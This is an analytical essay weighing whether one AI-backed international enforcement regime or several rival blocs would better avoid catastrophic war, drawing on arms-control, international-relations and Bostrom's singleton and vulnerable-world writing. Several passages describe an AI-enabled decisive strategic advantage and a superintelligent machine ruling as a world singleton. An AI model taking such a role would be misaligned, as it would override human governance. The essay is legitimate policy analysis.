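# One AI-backed enforcement regime or several rival ones: which is more likely to avoid catastrophic conflict

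## What is being compared, and what counts as avoiding catastrophe

States make rules for one another, such as bans on nuclear tests, limits on missiles, and prohibitions on seizing a neighbour's land. Police and courts enforce the law inside a country, but there is no real equivalent between countries, so a government thinking of breaking a rule mainly has to worry about how other governments will respond. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change this by making violations much easier to detect and punish. One state might hold that power, several states might share it, or rival powers might each have their own version. People who study war and AI disagree about which outcome would carry the smallest risk of catastrophe.

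Catastrophic conflict means organised violence, within or between states, on the scale of a world war or a nuclear war, or worse. If only violence between states counted, a world government would avoid catastrophic conflict by definition, because any fighting under it would be classed as rebellion.

### What an enforcement regime does

An enforcement regime is a system that detects violations of a set of rules between states, decides on a response and can compel compliance. The arms control debates around 1960 focused mostly on detection, which Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought was a mistake. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the consequences outweigh the gains from cheating. In 1961 he distinguished between restorative and punitive measures,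 as Roberts describes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, while punitive measures go further and threaten to leave the violator worse off. A state that expects only restoration has little reason not to cheat, because it gains something if it isn't caught and ends up back where it started if it is.

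A hypothetical example shows how much deterrence depends on the response to a violation. Suppose a violator keeps its whole gain unless other states both detect the violation and act on it, and suppose they are 90% likely to detect it but only 10% likely to act once they do. The chance of punishment is then 9%, so to deter cheating, the penalty must be about ten times the gain, in addition to the loss of the gain itself. Perfect detection would only reduce that to nine times the gain. If the other states were certain to act on what they detected, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain would be enough, even with detection still at 90%.

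AI could most clearly help with detection. Roberts notes that in 1961, watching for nuclear tests meant pointing a few advanced technologies at Soviet test sites. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and checking compliance meant following many kinds of activity in a very large number of countries, some of it possibly in private factories. Much of that work is labour-intensive, and AI systems can go through more satellite images, customs records, purchase orders and intercepted messages than any intelligence agency could hire people to examine. They would help less where the rule is vague. For example, the ban on biological weapons allows defensive work and forbids offensive work, and the two can look much alike from outside the laboratory.

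Deciding is harder to speed up. Governments dispute evidence, sometimes with good reason. Roberts gives two American cases. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration apparently failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. An AI system could assemble a case faster and test it against innocent explanations. But if one government trained the system and the others cannot inspect it, they will be just as suspicious of its findings. States also differ in how much they care about a given violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states cared little about North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's. States could try to get around these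 problems by agreeing in advance that a machine will respond to a given violation in a given way. That would prevent them from backing out, but it would also remove the chance to notice a mistake.

The tools for compelling compliance might include autonomous weapons, cyberattacks on a violator's military networks, and denial of AI itself. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute. A government that controlled those firms could do the same. Segal also reports that Anthropic's Claude model was already supporting US military operations in Iran while the Pentagon and the company were in dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Compelling a nuclear power to comply would be much harder than supporting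 a military campaign. A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, can refuse almost any demand that affects its survival, and no state is known to have lost that ability because of a rival's AI.

### Three arrangements, none of them complete

Control over such a system could take three forms. Under *dominance by one state*, one state, perhaps with dependent allies, controls the only effective AI-backed enforcement regime. Under a *jointly governed regime*, several powers share control of the only such regime. Under *rival blocs*, two or more regimes are each supreme in their own sphere, and none can compel the others.

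None of the three exists in full today. The United States comes closest to dominance. According to Segal, it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for training and running AI, in May 2025, compared with 15% for China. But this lead does not give it the power to compel others, and Segal still describes the AI world as bipolar. Private firms rather than the government build the leading American models, and Segal considers it an open question whether the firms or the state should govern AI.

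Joint government is further off. The UN Security Council partly resembles it, since Roberts describes the Council as the court of last resort for noncompliance with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But any of its five permanent members can veto action. On AI, the United States and China have got no further than talks. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that a September summit in Washington produced plans for a channel to handle AI-related incidents and for a dialogue on AI in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that there was no formal AI agreement.

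In a pledge that followed in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has reportedly explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge therefore gives at least the outline of a rule, but neither side has yet announced how a breach would be detected, judged or punished.

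Rival blocs are the closest match to present conditions, but only a loose one. Neither the United States nor China has an AI system that polices the conduct of all its partners, and many states belong to neither sphere. Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as all hoping to gain an advantage in some part of the technology so that they depend less on either country.

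Much of the writing on AI uses the term "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself.

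Dominance by one state would be a singleton if it were complete enough, but a jointly governed regime might well not be one. An enforcement regime can be much narrower than a world government. Powers could share control of a body that polices nuclear weapons and large AI projects while leaving taxes and borders to national governments, and that body might not survive if one of those powers turned against it.

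### Anarchy, hierarchy and polarity

Scholars of international relations call the world an anarchy, meaning that no authority can enforce rules on all states. A system with such an authority is a hierarchy. An anarchy can be quite orderly. Polarity is the number of great powers in the system, which can be one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or more (multipolar). Europe before 1914 was multipolar, the Cold War was bipolar, and most scholars describe the years after the Soviet collapse as unipolar, though the system was an anarchy in all three periods.

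In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the Yale political scientist Monteiro gives a reason for caution about treating the American record since 1991 as a trial run for a single enforcer. He defines a unipole as the only great power in a system that remains anarchic, because its preponderance is incomplete and other states keep significant freedom of action. If it became powerful enough to control the external behaviour of all the others, it would be a hegemon and the system would be a hierarchy. Monteiro says explicitly that his theory would then no longer apply.

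Monteiro sorts the remaining states by whether they can deter the unipole. He calls a state a major power if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, and his examples are the eight nuclear-armed states other than the United States, including North Korea. As long as states like these can refuse the strongest state and survive, it is only a unipole. AI might take a state beyond unipolarity by giving it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Bostrom thinks a singleton could plausibly arise this way, with the leader using its technological superiority to stop anyone else from catching up.

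Evidence about unipolar systems therefore does not automatically apply to a hegemon, and could make one look either more or less dangerous than it would be. American forces fought several weaker states after the Cold War, but a true hegemon might not have to, since resistance would be hopeless. The absence of war between great powers in the same years is weak evidence of how a hegemon would behave once nobody could restrain it. Empires are the closer precedent. Monteiro excludes them from his theory, naming ancient Egypt, Persia, China and Rome, because a unipolar system consists of many legally equal states and an empire denies that equality. But all four had neighbours they never controlled, and nobody has observed a full hierarchy on a world scale.

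Waltz (2000), the leading theorist of anarchy in international politics, wrote that "the sure way to abolish war, then, is to abolish international politics". Hierarchy would be the obvious cure if wars happened simply because nothing prevents them, but Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that anarchy alone does not explain them. War is destructive, so two rational states should both prefer some settlement to fighting. A simple model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, illustrates this. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100, the stronger side would win a war with 80% probability, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. War is then worth 64 to the stronger side and 16 to the weaker, on average, and any division that gives the stronger side between 64 and 84 leaves both better off. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states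 might still fail to agree. One is private information, because each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff about them. The other is a commitment problem, in which the bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to honour it later. A declining state may attack a rising one early for this reason.

This bargaining view makes it clearer what an enforcement regime would have to do. Detection can help with the problem of private information, though it should work better for missiles than for resolve, which can't be observed directly. The power to compel can help with the commitment problem, because a state can rely on a promise that a third party will enforce, but it doesn't make the enforcer's own promises more credible.

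### Four measures of a stable order

People who call an arrangement stable may mean that wars are rare, that wars are small, that great powers don't fight each other, or that the order lasts a long time. An arrangement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A simple count of wars ignores differences in their size. Powell cites figures for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average. Only six lasted five years or more, and Powell notes that such long wars are among the most destructive. An arrangement that prevented half of the shorter wars but made one additional long war likely would greatly reduce the count, yet it might lead to far more deaths.

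War between great powers is closer to what matters, since great powers have the means to fight on a catastrophic scale. But using it to compare systems can mislead, because a unipolar system has only one great power and so cannot have such a war. Monteiro accepts this and instead examines wars between the unipole and other states, and wars among those other states. The measure would also exclude a civil war inside a very large state, however many people it killed.

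Duration has caused the most confusion, partly because, as Monteiro recounts, Waltz changed his definition of stability. In 1964 Waltz defined a system's stability by how long it lasts and how peacefully adjustments occur within it. In 1979 he dropped the requirement of peace, and in 1993 he wrote that combining durability and peace had been a mistake. William Wohlforth, who argued in 1999 that American unipolarity was stable, returned to the 1964 definition, while Monteiro abandons the term "stability".

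The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. According to a reader's 2021 notes on *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz's 1993 article, he called the multipolar world extremely stable, because it took the Second World War to end it, but also prone to war. He called the bipolar world more peaceful but less stable. A reader who applied the 1964 definition to the sentence "multipolarity is stable" would conclude nearly the opposite of what Waltz meant.

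The size of wars matters most for avoiding catastrophe. Their frequency matters mostly because small wars can grow into large ones or draw in larger powers. How long an order lasts has no value in itself, since a long-lived order can still be bloody. Duration matters when an order is dangerous to set up or would collapse violently.

### The risk of getting there and the risk of living there

Each arrangement carries two kinds of risk. Trying to set it up could cause a catastrophic conflict, and once it is in place, such a conflict could break out in any year. Supporters of a single regime tend to focus on the second risk and opponents on the first, so the two sides can talk past each other.

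Suppose, purely for illustration, that establishing a single regime carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year under it carries a further 0.05% risk. Suppose also that establishing rivalry carries no risk, because something like it already exists, but each year of it carries a 0.3% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe within *t* years is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9995<sup>*t*</sup> for the single regime and 1 − 0.997<sup>*t*</sup> for rivalry. Over 20 years, the chance is about 11% for the single regime and 6% for rivalry. Over 100 years, it is about 14% and 26%. The two risks are equal at about 42 years. Two people who agree on all these inputs could therefore still want opposite policies if one is thinking about the next two decades and the other about the next century.

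The crossing point is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Years until the totals cross |
|---|---|
| No change | 42 |
| Establishing the single regime carries a 1% risk | 4 |
| Establishing the single regime carries a 20% risk | 89 |
| The single regime's yearly risk is 0.2% | 105 |
| Rivalry's yearly risk is 0.1% | 211 |

Nobody knows the real values with nearly enough precision to pick a row. The first number also depends on how the regime is established. Bostrom singles out the danger of one nation trying to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power. A regime that the major powers built by consent might be far less dangerous to establish. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be risky, so the zero for rivalry is probably too low.

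The example also simplifies by assuming a constant yearly risk. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are common to several different routes to war, which suggests that the danger under rivalry would be concentrated in the years when one bloc was pulling ahead. The example also assumes that the single regime lasts. If it fell apart after 30 years and rivalry returned, it would not have prevented enough risk to offset the 10% risk taken in creating it. It would have to survive the full 42 years to do that, even without counting any violence in its collapse.

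## The case for a single enforcement regime

People who favour a single enforcement regime worry most about letting rivalry continue. They argue that new weapons keep raising the yearly risk that rivalry leads to catastrophe, and that only a power no state can defy could bring that risk close to zero.

### Hobbes's common power

The argument goes back to *Leviathan* (1651), which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English civil wars. Hobbes argues that people with no government over them would be roughly equal, because even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. Someone who only wanted to be left alone would still have a reason to attack first, since a neighbour might be planning to attack. Hobbes concludes that agreements would not help much ("covenants, without the sword, are but words"), because whoever kept his side first would have no assurance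 that the other would follow.

Hobbes's solution is for everyone to hand over the use of force to a common power, the sovereign, which punishes people who break their agreements. Once the punishment for breaking a promise outweighs the gain, other people can rely on the promise, and they have much less reason to strike first. In modern terms, the sovereign solves the commitment problem among its subjects.

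Hobbes saw that rulers live in a state of nature with one another. He compares kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. Yet he did not propose a sovereign over them, because kings protect their subjects' work and trade by keeping up their forces, so rivalry between states does not produce the misery that individuals would suffer without a government. States are also harder to destroy than people, and no single enemy could have destroyed seventeenth-century France in a surprise attack.

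Both points depend on what weapons can do. A country that a rival could destroy in an afternoon is much closer to Hobbes's vulnerable individual than France was in 1651. *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* points out that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell judged most of Hobbes's philosophy harshly but recommended between countries the kind of politics that Hobbes had recommended inside them. Hobbes also wanted the sovereign's power to be undivided, partly because he thought dividing it would make it less effective. If he was right, that counts against sharing control of an enforcement regime among several governments.

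### Wohlforth on peace through inequality

Hobbes's remedy needs a power that everyone must obey. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, makes a more modest claim, that one state can keep the peace among the great powers simply by being much stronger than the rest. He argues that American unipolarity was peaceful and durable, contrary to the conventional view at the time that it was prone to conflict and would not last.

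He starts with contests between leading states over who will run the system. Such a contest needs a challenger with some hope of winning. If the leader is far ahead in economic, military and technological strength at once, no other state has that hope, so none builds its policy around a challenge, and the leader has no rival to fear.

The size of the gap in power matters because evenly matched states can easily disagree about who would win. In Powell's model, the disputed territory is worth 100, and a fifth of that value is lost in any war. If each side forms its own estimate of its chances, no settlement will satisfy both when the two estimates add up to more than 125%. Two evenly matched states pass that threshold if each puts its chances at 63%. If one side would win 95% of the time and knows it, the other would have to put its own chances at 31%, about six times the true figure of 5%.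 Governments can make errors that large, but an obvious gap makes them less likely.

Wohlforth also argues that two weaker neighbours that fear each other may start an arms race, and that their quarrel can draw in larger powers. A dominant state can calm such disputes, for example by guaranteeing the security of both sides, and it has a motive to do so because regional arms races could produce the rivals it wants to avoid. The weaker states can side with the dominant state or form an alliance against it. Opposing it means paying for large forces and risking its hostility, while each ally is tempted to leave the spending to the others. As long as opposition looks expensive and unlikely to work, most weaker states gain more by siding with the dominant state.

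Geography helps the arrangement last. Earlier bids for dominance came from powers such as France and Germany, whose neighbours had to fear invasion and formed coalitions that stopped them. The United States has an ocean on either side, and a European or Asian state that grew strong enough to challenge it would alarm its own neighbours first. In 1999, Wohlforth saw US withdrawal from international affairs as the main threat to the arrangement. His geographic argument applies poorly to AI. Oceans don't stop a rival from copying a model's design or stealing the model itself, so a lead in AI could shrink much faster than a lead in ships and aircraft.

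In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth argues that states also fight over status, which people want for its own sake. Drawing on psychology and sociology, he expects this desire to lead to war more often when several states are about equal. Their ranking is then ambiguous, so more of them are dissatisfied and inclined to fight over it than when one state is far ahead. He concludes that a return to bipolarity or multipolarity would make war more likely, even between great powers with little material reason to fight.

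It is unclear how far findings about people apply to governments. If they do, they favour dominance by one state over joint government, because a council of equals would keep the ambiguous ranking that Wohlforth considers dangerous. Monteiro disputes the more basic claim that unipolarity is peaceful, because the strongest state and the weaker ones can still fight.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

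Bostrom argues for a singleton because he thinks any singleton could solve coordination problems on a world scale. In an arms race, one of his examples, each state arms because the others do, and none can safely stop alone, even if all would be better off stopping together. A singleton could fix this without running daily life. He suggests that a superintelligent machine could stay almost invisible, guaranteeing security while the world's inhabitants pursued their own goals. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

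*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more specific reason for wanting such a power. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

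Bostrom calls the current state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't watch their populations closely enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, including ordinary self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

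He describes four ways in which a technology could bring disaster under these conditions:

| Type | Bostrom's illustration | How the disaster happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | A hidden risk catches out even well-coordinated people | More caution and study beforehand |
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people out of billions choose to use it | Preventive policing in every country |
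| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions do far more damage than they really do | Very many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Global governance that makes every state regulate |

Type 2a bears most directly on war between great powers. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the superpowers became safer in the 1960s, when both had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, partly because submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would have known that it could survive by striking first and would probably be destroyed if it waited. Mutual fear could then have led to war between two governments that both preferred peace. He lists AI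 among the technologies that might create incentives to strike first, and notes that advances in sensing, data processing and AI already threaten the deterrents of states with small arsenals.

Bostrom finds gentler remedies too weak to work in general. Stopping technology altogether would require an end to inventive activity nearly everywhere. Slowing the most dangerous lines of research is more realistic, and he recommends it, but it would mostly delay the danger. Making people less destructive would help less than one might expect. If devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one to 100,000 willing people, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the number of such people would lower the chance of devastation by only about six percentage points. Bostrom roughly estimates that such a halving would remove 5% or 10% of the Type 1 risk.

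He therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let a state intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It would not prevent a nuclear first strike, because the attacker would be the government itself. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. To prevent a first strike, a global governing body would order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as closely as necessary. It could also keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild one. And it could force a reluctant state to police its own population, which would matter if a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions.

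Part of this is true by definition, because Bostrom uses "effective global governance" to mean a capacity to solve such problems reliably. Whether a real institution could ever have that capacity is a separate question. The argument also supports a single regime more strongly for some dangers than for others. Two rival blocs could each police their own populations against Type 1 threats, but they would have no authority above them to stop one bloc from attacking the other, or to step in if one neglected its policing.

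Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, and does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. His argument therefore gives a reason for a single regime, but other reasons could outweigh it.

### What AI adds

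Hobbes's sovereign and Bostrom's global governance would both need enormous numbers of people to watch for violations, but AI could do much of that work. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people full time in a country of about 16 million. At that rate, watching the whole world would take roughly 45 million officers. Bostrom instead imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. For the population of 2019, the total is around $1.1 trillion a year. A regime that dealt only with states could presumably spend far less, because it would watch weapons plants, laboratories and data centres instead of private lives.

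AI could also make enforcement less dependent on people's willingness to fight. An international force today needs governments to send soldiers, and those governments may refuse when they expect casualties or have friendly relations with the violator. Using machines instead of soldiers would remove the concern about casualties, and a regime that controlled the machines directly could act without the consent of governments friendly to the violator. That would strengthen deterrence, which is weak when a violator doubts that anyone will respond. But soldiers and officials can also refuse abusive orders, and a regime that needed few of them would lack that safeguard.

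Another argument for a single regime is speed. Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He notes that both superpowers accepted that the threat from nuclear weapons was real, yet the world achieved only limited disarmament. To allow a quick response, he prefers building the monitoring system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused until an emergency. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system.

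AI might supply the judgement as well as the labour. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, argues that no empire or ideology has ever run the whole of civilisation because humans are not intelligent enough to make consistently good decisions on that scale. A sufficiently advanced AI might be intelligent enough. Zweibelson, who was working for US Space Command, thinks such a system could either free humanity from war or trigger a catastrophic war between those who had it and those still trying to build it. Greater intelligence alone would not solve the commitment problem, though, because in Fearon's argument the problem arises even between rational states.

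### A leading coalition or a world authority

Supporters of a single regime disagree about who should control it. Some want a commanding lead for a state or coalition they trust. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI much smarter than humans would bring a decisive military advantage, possibly enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He wanted the United States and its allies to build it first, with enough of a lead to take safety seriously, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

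Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar plan the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, until their best option was to accept the coalition's terms. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies held after the Cold War.

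Both men made these proposals in 2024, and the proposals may not fully reflect their current views. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, but he put more weight on restraining the democracies themselves. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and called for great care with fully autonomous weapons.

If the United States supplied a democratic coalition's AI systems and forces, and its allies could not act without it, one state would dominate. If the members could veto one another, they would share control, but countries outside the coalition would still have no say in the regime. The case for a coalition therefore depends on how it would treat outsiders after it had won, when it no longer needed their cooperation.

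Russell belongs to the other group, which wants an authority above all states. By the time he lectured on the subject in Australia in 1950, he had been arguing for more than thirty years that lasting peace required an international authority with exclusive control of all major weapons. The Spectator (1947) reported that he considered resolutions outlawing the atomic bomb futile. He thought more highly of the Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and believed that its inspections might prevent countries from making bombs in peacetime. But he insisted that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent them from making bombs once a war had begun.

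Support for a world authority and support for a single dominant state overlap, because a world authority might need a dominant state to set it up. Russell wanted the Soviet Union to accept world government or international control of atomic energy, and Perkins (1994) describes his support for war against the Soviets as conditional on their behaviour. Bostrom also leaves room for both routes. He writes that one superpower could in theory stabilise a vulnerable world by becoming dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency, but he does not claim that such a solution would be legitimate.

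### Why Russell's prediction failed

A prediction Russell made around 1950 offers a test of this line of thought. According to the summary of the German version of his essay, *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World State"), he expected that by the end of the twentieth century either humanity would be extinct, a catastrophe would have reduced a small remnant to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world and hold a monopoly of the most important weapons. None of these happened. In 2000 the United States was far stronger than any other country, but it could not govern Russia or China, which still had nuclear weapons.

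Russell expected the American monopoly to end. In an essay written before Japan's surrender in 1945, he said that the Soviet Union and Britain would soon start work on their own bombs, and that nations would probably fight over uranium. He did not foresee that rivals might both have the bomb and be too frightened to use it. George Orwell considered this possibility in *Future of Socialism* (1947), where he imagined two or three superstates that were unable to conquer one another. He thought this the worst outcome, because he expected each to be a slave society that no rebellion could overthrow. Mutual fear did help to prevent a nuclear war, without producing the worldwide slavery Orwell feared.

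UnHerd (2021) lists several other explanations for Russell's mistake. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people had feared, partly because a useful deterrent requires a whole arsenal and the means to deliver it. Luck may also have mattered. In 1983, a Soviet early warning system wrongly showed an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realised it was a false alarm.

The failed prediction counts less against the case for a single regime if the world avoided catastrophe by luck. Suppose Russell was 90% sure that there would be a catastrophe by 2000 unless a world government came first. Over 50 years, that implies a risk of about 4.5% a year and a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe. That chance would be 61% if the risk were 1% a year, and 90% if it were 0.2%. Avoiding catastrophe for those 50 years is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as 4.5%. But it does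 little to distinguish 0.2% from 1%, and a risk of 1% a year would still make a catastrophe more likely than not within 70 years.

Experts disagree widely about how likely nuclear war between the superpowers was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a collection of near misses, that they had less than an even chance of avoiding it. He also notes that scholars including Waltz have consistently thought the risk very low. Near misses are hard to interpret because each shows both that something went wrong and that something else stopped it from getting worse.

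People who still think Russell was broadly right argue that AI could remove the conditions that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Neither side found a reliable way to intercept a large missile attack, so neither could hope to win. AI could speed up military research enough to change that, or make it possible to find and destroy an enemy's weapons before they were launched. The materials for a nuclear bomb are hard to make, which has kept the number of nuclear powers to nine. AI might help people create biological weapons that need no such materials. A world authority would also be easier to run than in 1950, when it would have needed huge numbers of human inspectors.

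Some also argue from history. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and points to a trend from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The record since Russell's day is more mixed. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. International institutions have grown over the same period but have not gained the monopoly of force that Russell thought essential.

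The claim that AI changes the premises may be correct, but it rests on forecasts about particular technologies. The claim would be much stronger if AI made it possible to disarm a nuclear power reliably, and much weaker if AI also made submarines and missiles harder to find. Defenders sometimes argue more generally that rivalry between ever more powerful AI systems could not continue for centuries without one side winning. Russell made a similar judgement about nuclear rivalry, but he did not foresee that both sides could build weapons that would survive a first strike.

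## The case for several rival regimes

People who favour several regimes want armed rivals to keep holding one another in check, as the nuclear powers have done so far. They don't have to think well of any of the rivals. They worry that if a power without rivals turns aggressive or makes a terrible mistake, nothing outside it can stop it.

### How rivals check one another

The oldest version of this argument is balance-of-power theory. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others build up their own forces or join together against it, and a state that expects this response has less reason to attack. Nobody has to run the system or even want it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that balances keep forming because states want to survive and cannot rely on anyone else to protect them.

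According to balance-of-power theory, rivalry between states is more likely to preserve their independence than to keep the peace. The coalitions that stopped France fought for more than twenty years, until 1815. Great powers have also kept the balance by taking territory from weaker neighbours, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland between 1772 and 1795.

The word "stability" can obscure this drawback. Deutsch and Singer's 1964 article *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* defines a stable system as one that is likely to keep its essential characteristics and most of its members, and to avoid both domination by one nation and large-scale war. By that definition, a single regime would be unstable from the start, even if it never killed anyone.

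Rivalry also offers some insurance against failure. Suppose that any regime has a 10% chance of failing badly within a century, perhaps through a coup or a fault in its AI. Under a single regime, the whole world would then have a 10% chance of ending up under a failed one. With two blocs that fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, but the chance that at least one does is 19%. Rivalry therefore makes total failure rarer but partial failure more common. This is worthwhile if the surviving bloc can contain the damage, but not if the failed bloc starts a nuclear war or releases a pandemic. The two failures might also not be independent, since one hidden fault could affect both blocs if they copied each other's models or trained them in the same way.

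Smaller states also gain bargaining power, because they can threaten to change sides. Egypt expelled its Soviet military advisers in 1972 and had aligned itself with the United States by the end of the decade. A state whose police, banks and power stations ran on one bloc's AI would find it much harder to leave.

### Two powers or many

Supporters of rivalry disagree about how many rivals there should be. Waltz argued for two in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and Deutsch and Singer argued for more the same year.

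Waltz thought two powers would watch each other closely because each would know where the threat came from. Neither could ignore the other's gains or leave them to a third state, so each would respond early to a challenge. This would produce many crises, but he preferred crises to the wars that can follow when states let a problem grow.

With several great powers, it is less clear who should respond to a threat. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each had reasons to leave Germany to the others. Before 1914, allies needed each other too much. Germany could not afford to let Austria-Hungary collapse, so a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia pulled in most of Europe. The Cold War superpowers depended mainly on their own strength, so the balance between them survived when China broke with the Soviet Union.

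But two powers that watch everything may also react to everything. Waltz accepted this, and wrote in 1979 that the danger is overreaction in a bipolar world and miscalculation in a multipolar one. He considered overreaction the lesser evil, because it mostly costs money and leads to limited wars. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 casts some doubt on that ranking. The Cold War is also a poor test of his theory, since nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as bipolarity and either could have kept the peace. And a two-power balance ends if either power collapses, as happened when the Soviet Union fell and left only one superpower.

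Deutsch and Singer argue for a larger number of powers partly by counting the relationships between them. Among *N* powers there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. With more pairs, two states that oppose each other on one issue are more likely to need each other on another, or to share a partner who wants them to settle. These cross-cutting ties make it less likely that a single quarrel will split the whole system. Tight alliances undo this benefit because members can no longer deal freely with states on the other side.

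Deutsch and Singer also argue that a government with several rivals has to divide its limited attention among them. They suggest that a dispute is unlikely to escalate far if it takes up less than about a tenth of a government's attention to foreign policy. Arms races should slow down too, since each state knows that its neighbour's new weapons are partly meant for other states.

The weakness in the first argument is that every pair of powers that can trade can also fight. Whether adding powers increases the danger therefore depends on how quickly the risk per pair falls as governments divide their attention among more rivals. The table below gives a rough calculation, with the total risk of war between two powers set at 1 and each government dividing its attention equally.

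| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if each pair's risk falls in line with attention | Total risk if each pair's risk falls with the square of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4.00 | 0.57 |

The last column applies if a quarrel needs both governments' attention to escalate, and the column before it applies if one government's attention is enough. Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on something close to the last column, but they give no strong reason to expect it. Governments in a crisis also turn almost all their attention to one opponent, however many others there are, rather than dividing it equally.

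Deutsch and Singer accepted that multipolar systems might also destroy themselves in the long run, as powers dropped out one by one. They hoped that moving away from bipolarity would give the world time to find a more dependable basis for order, provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed.

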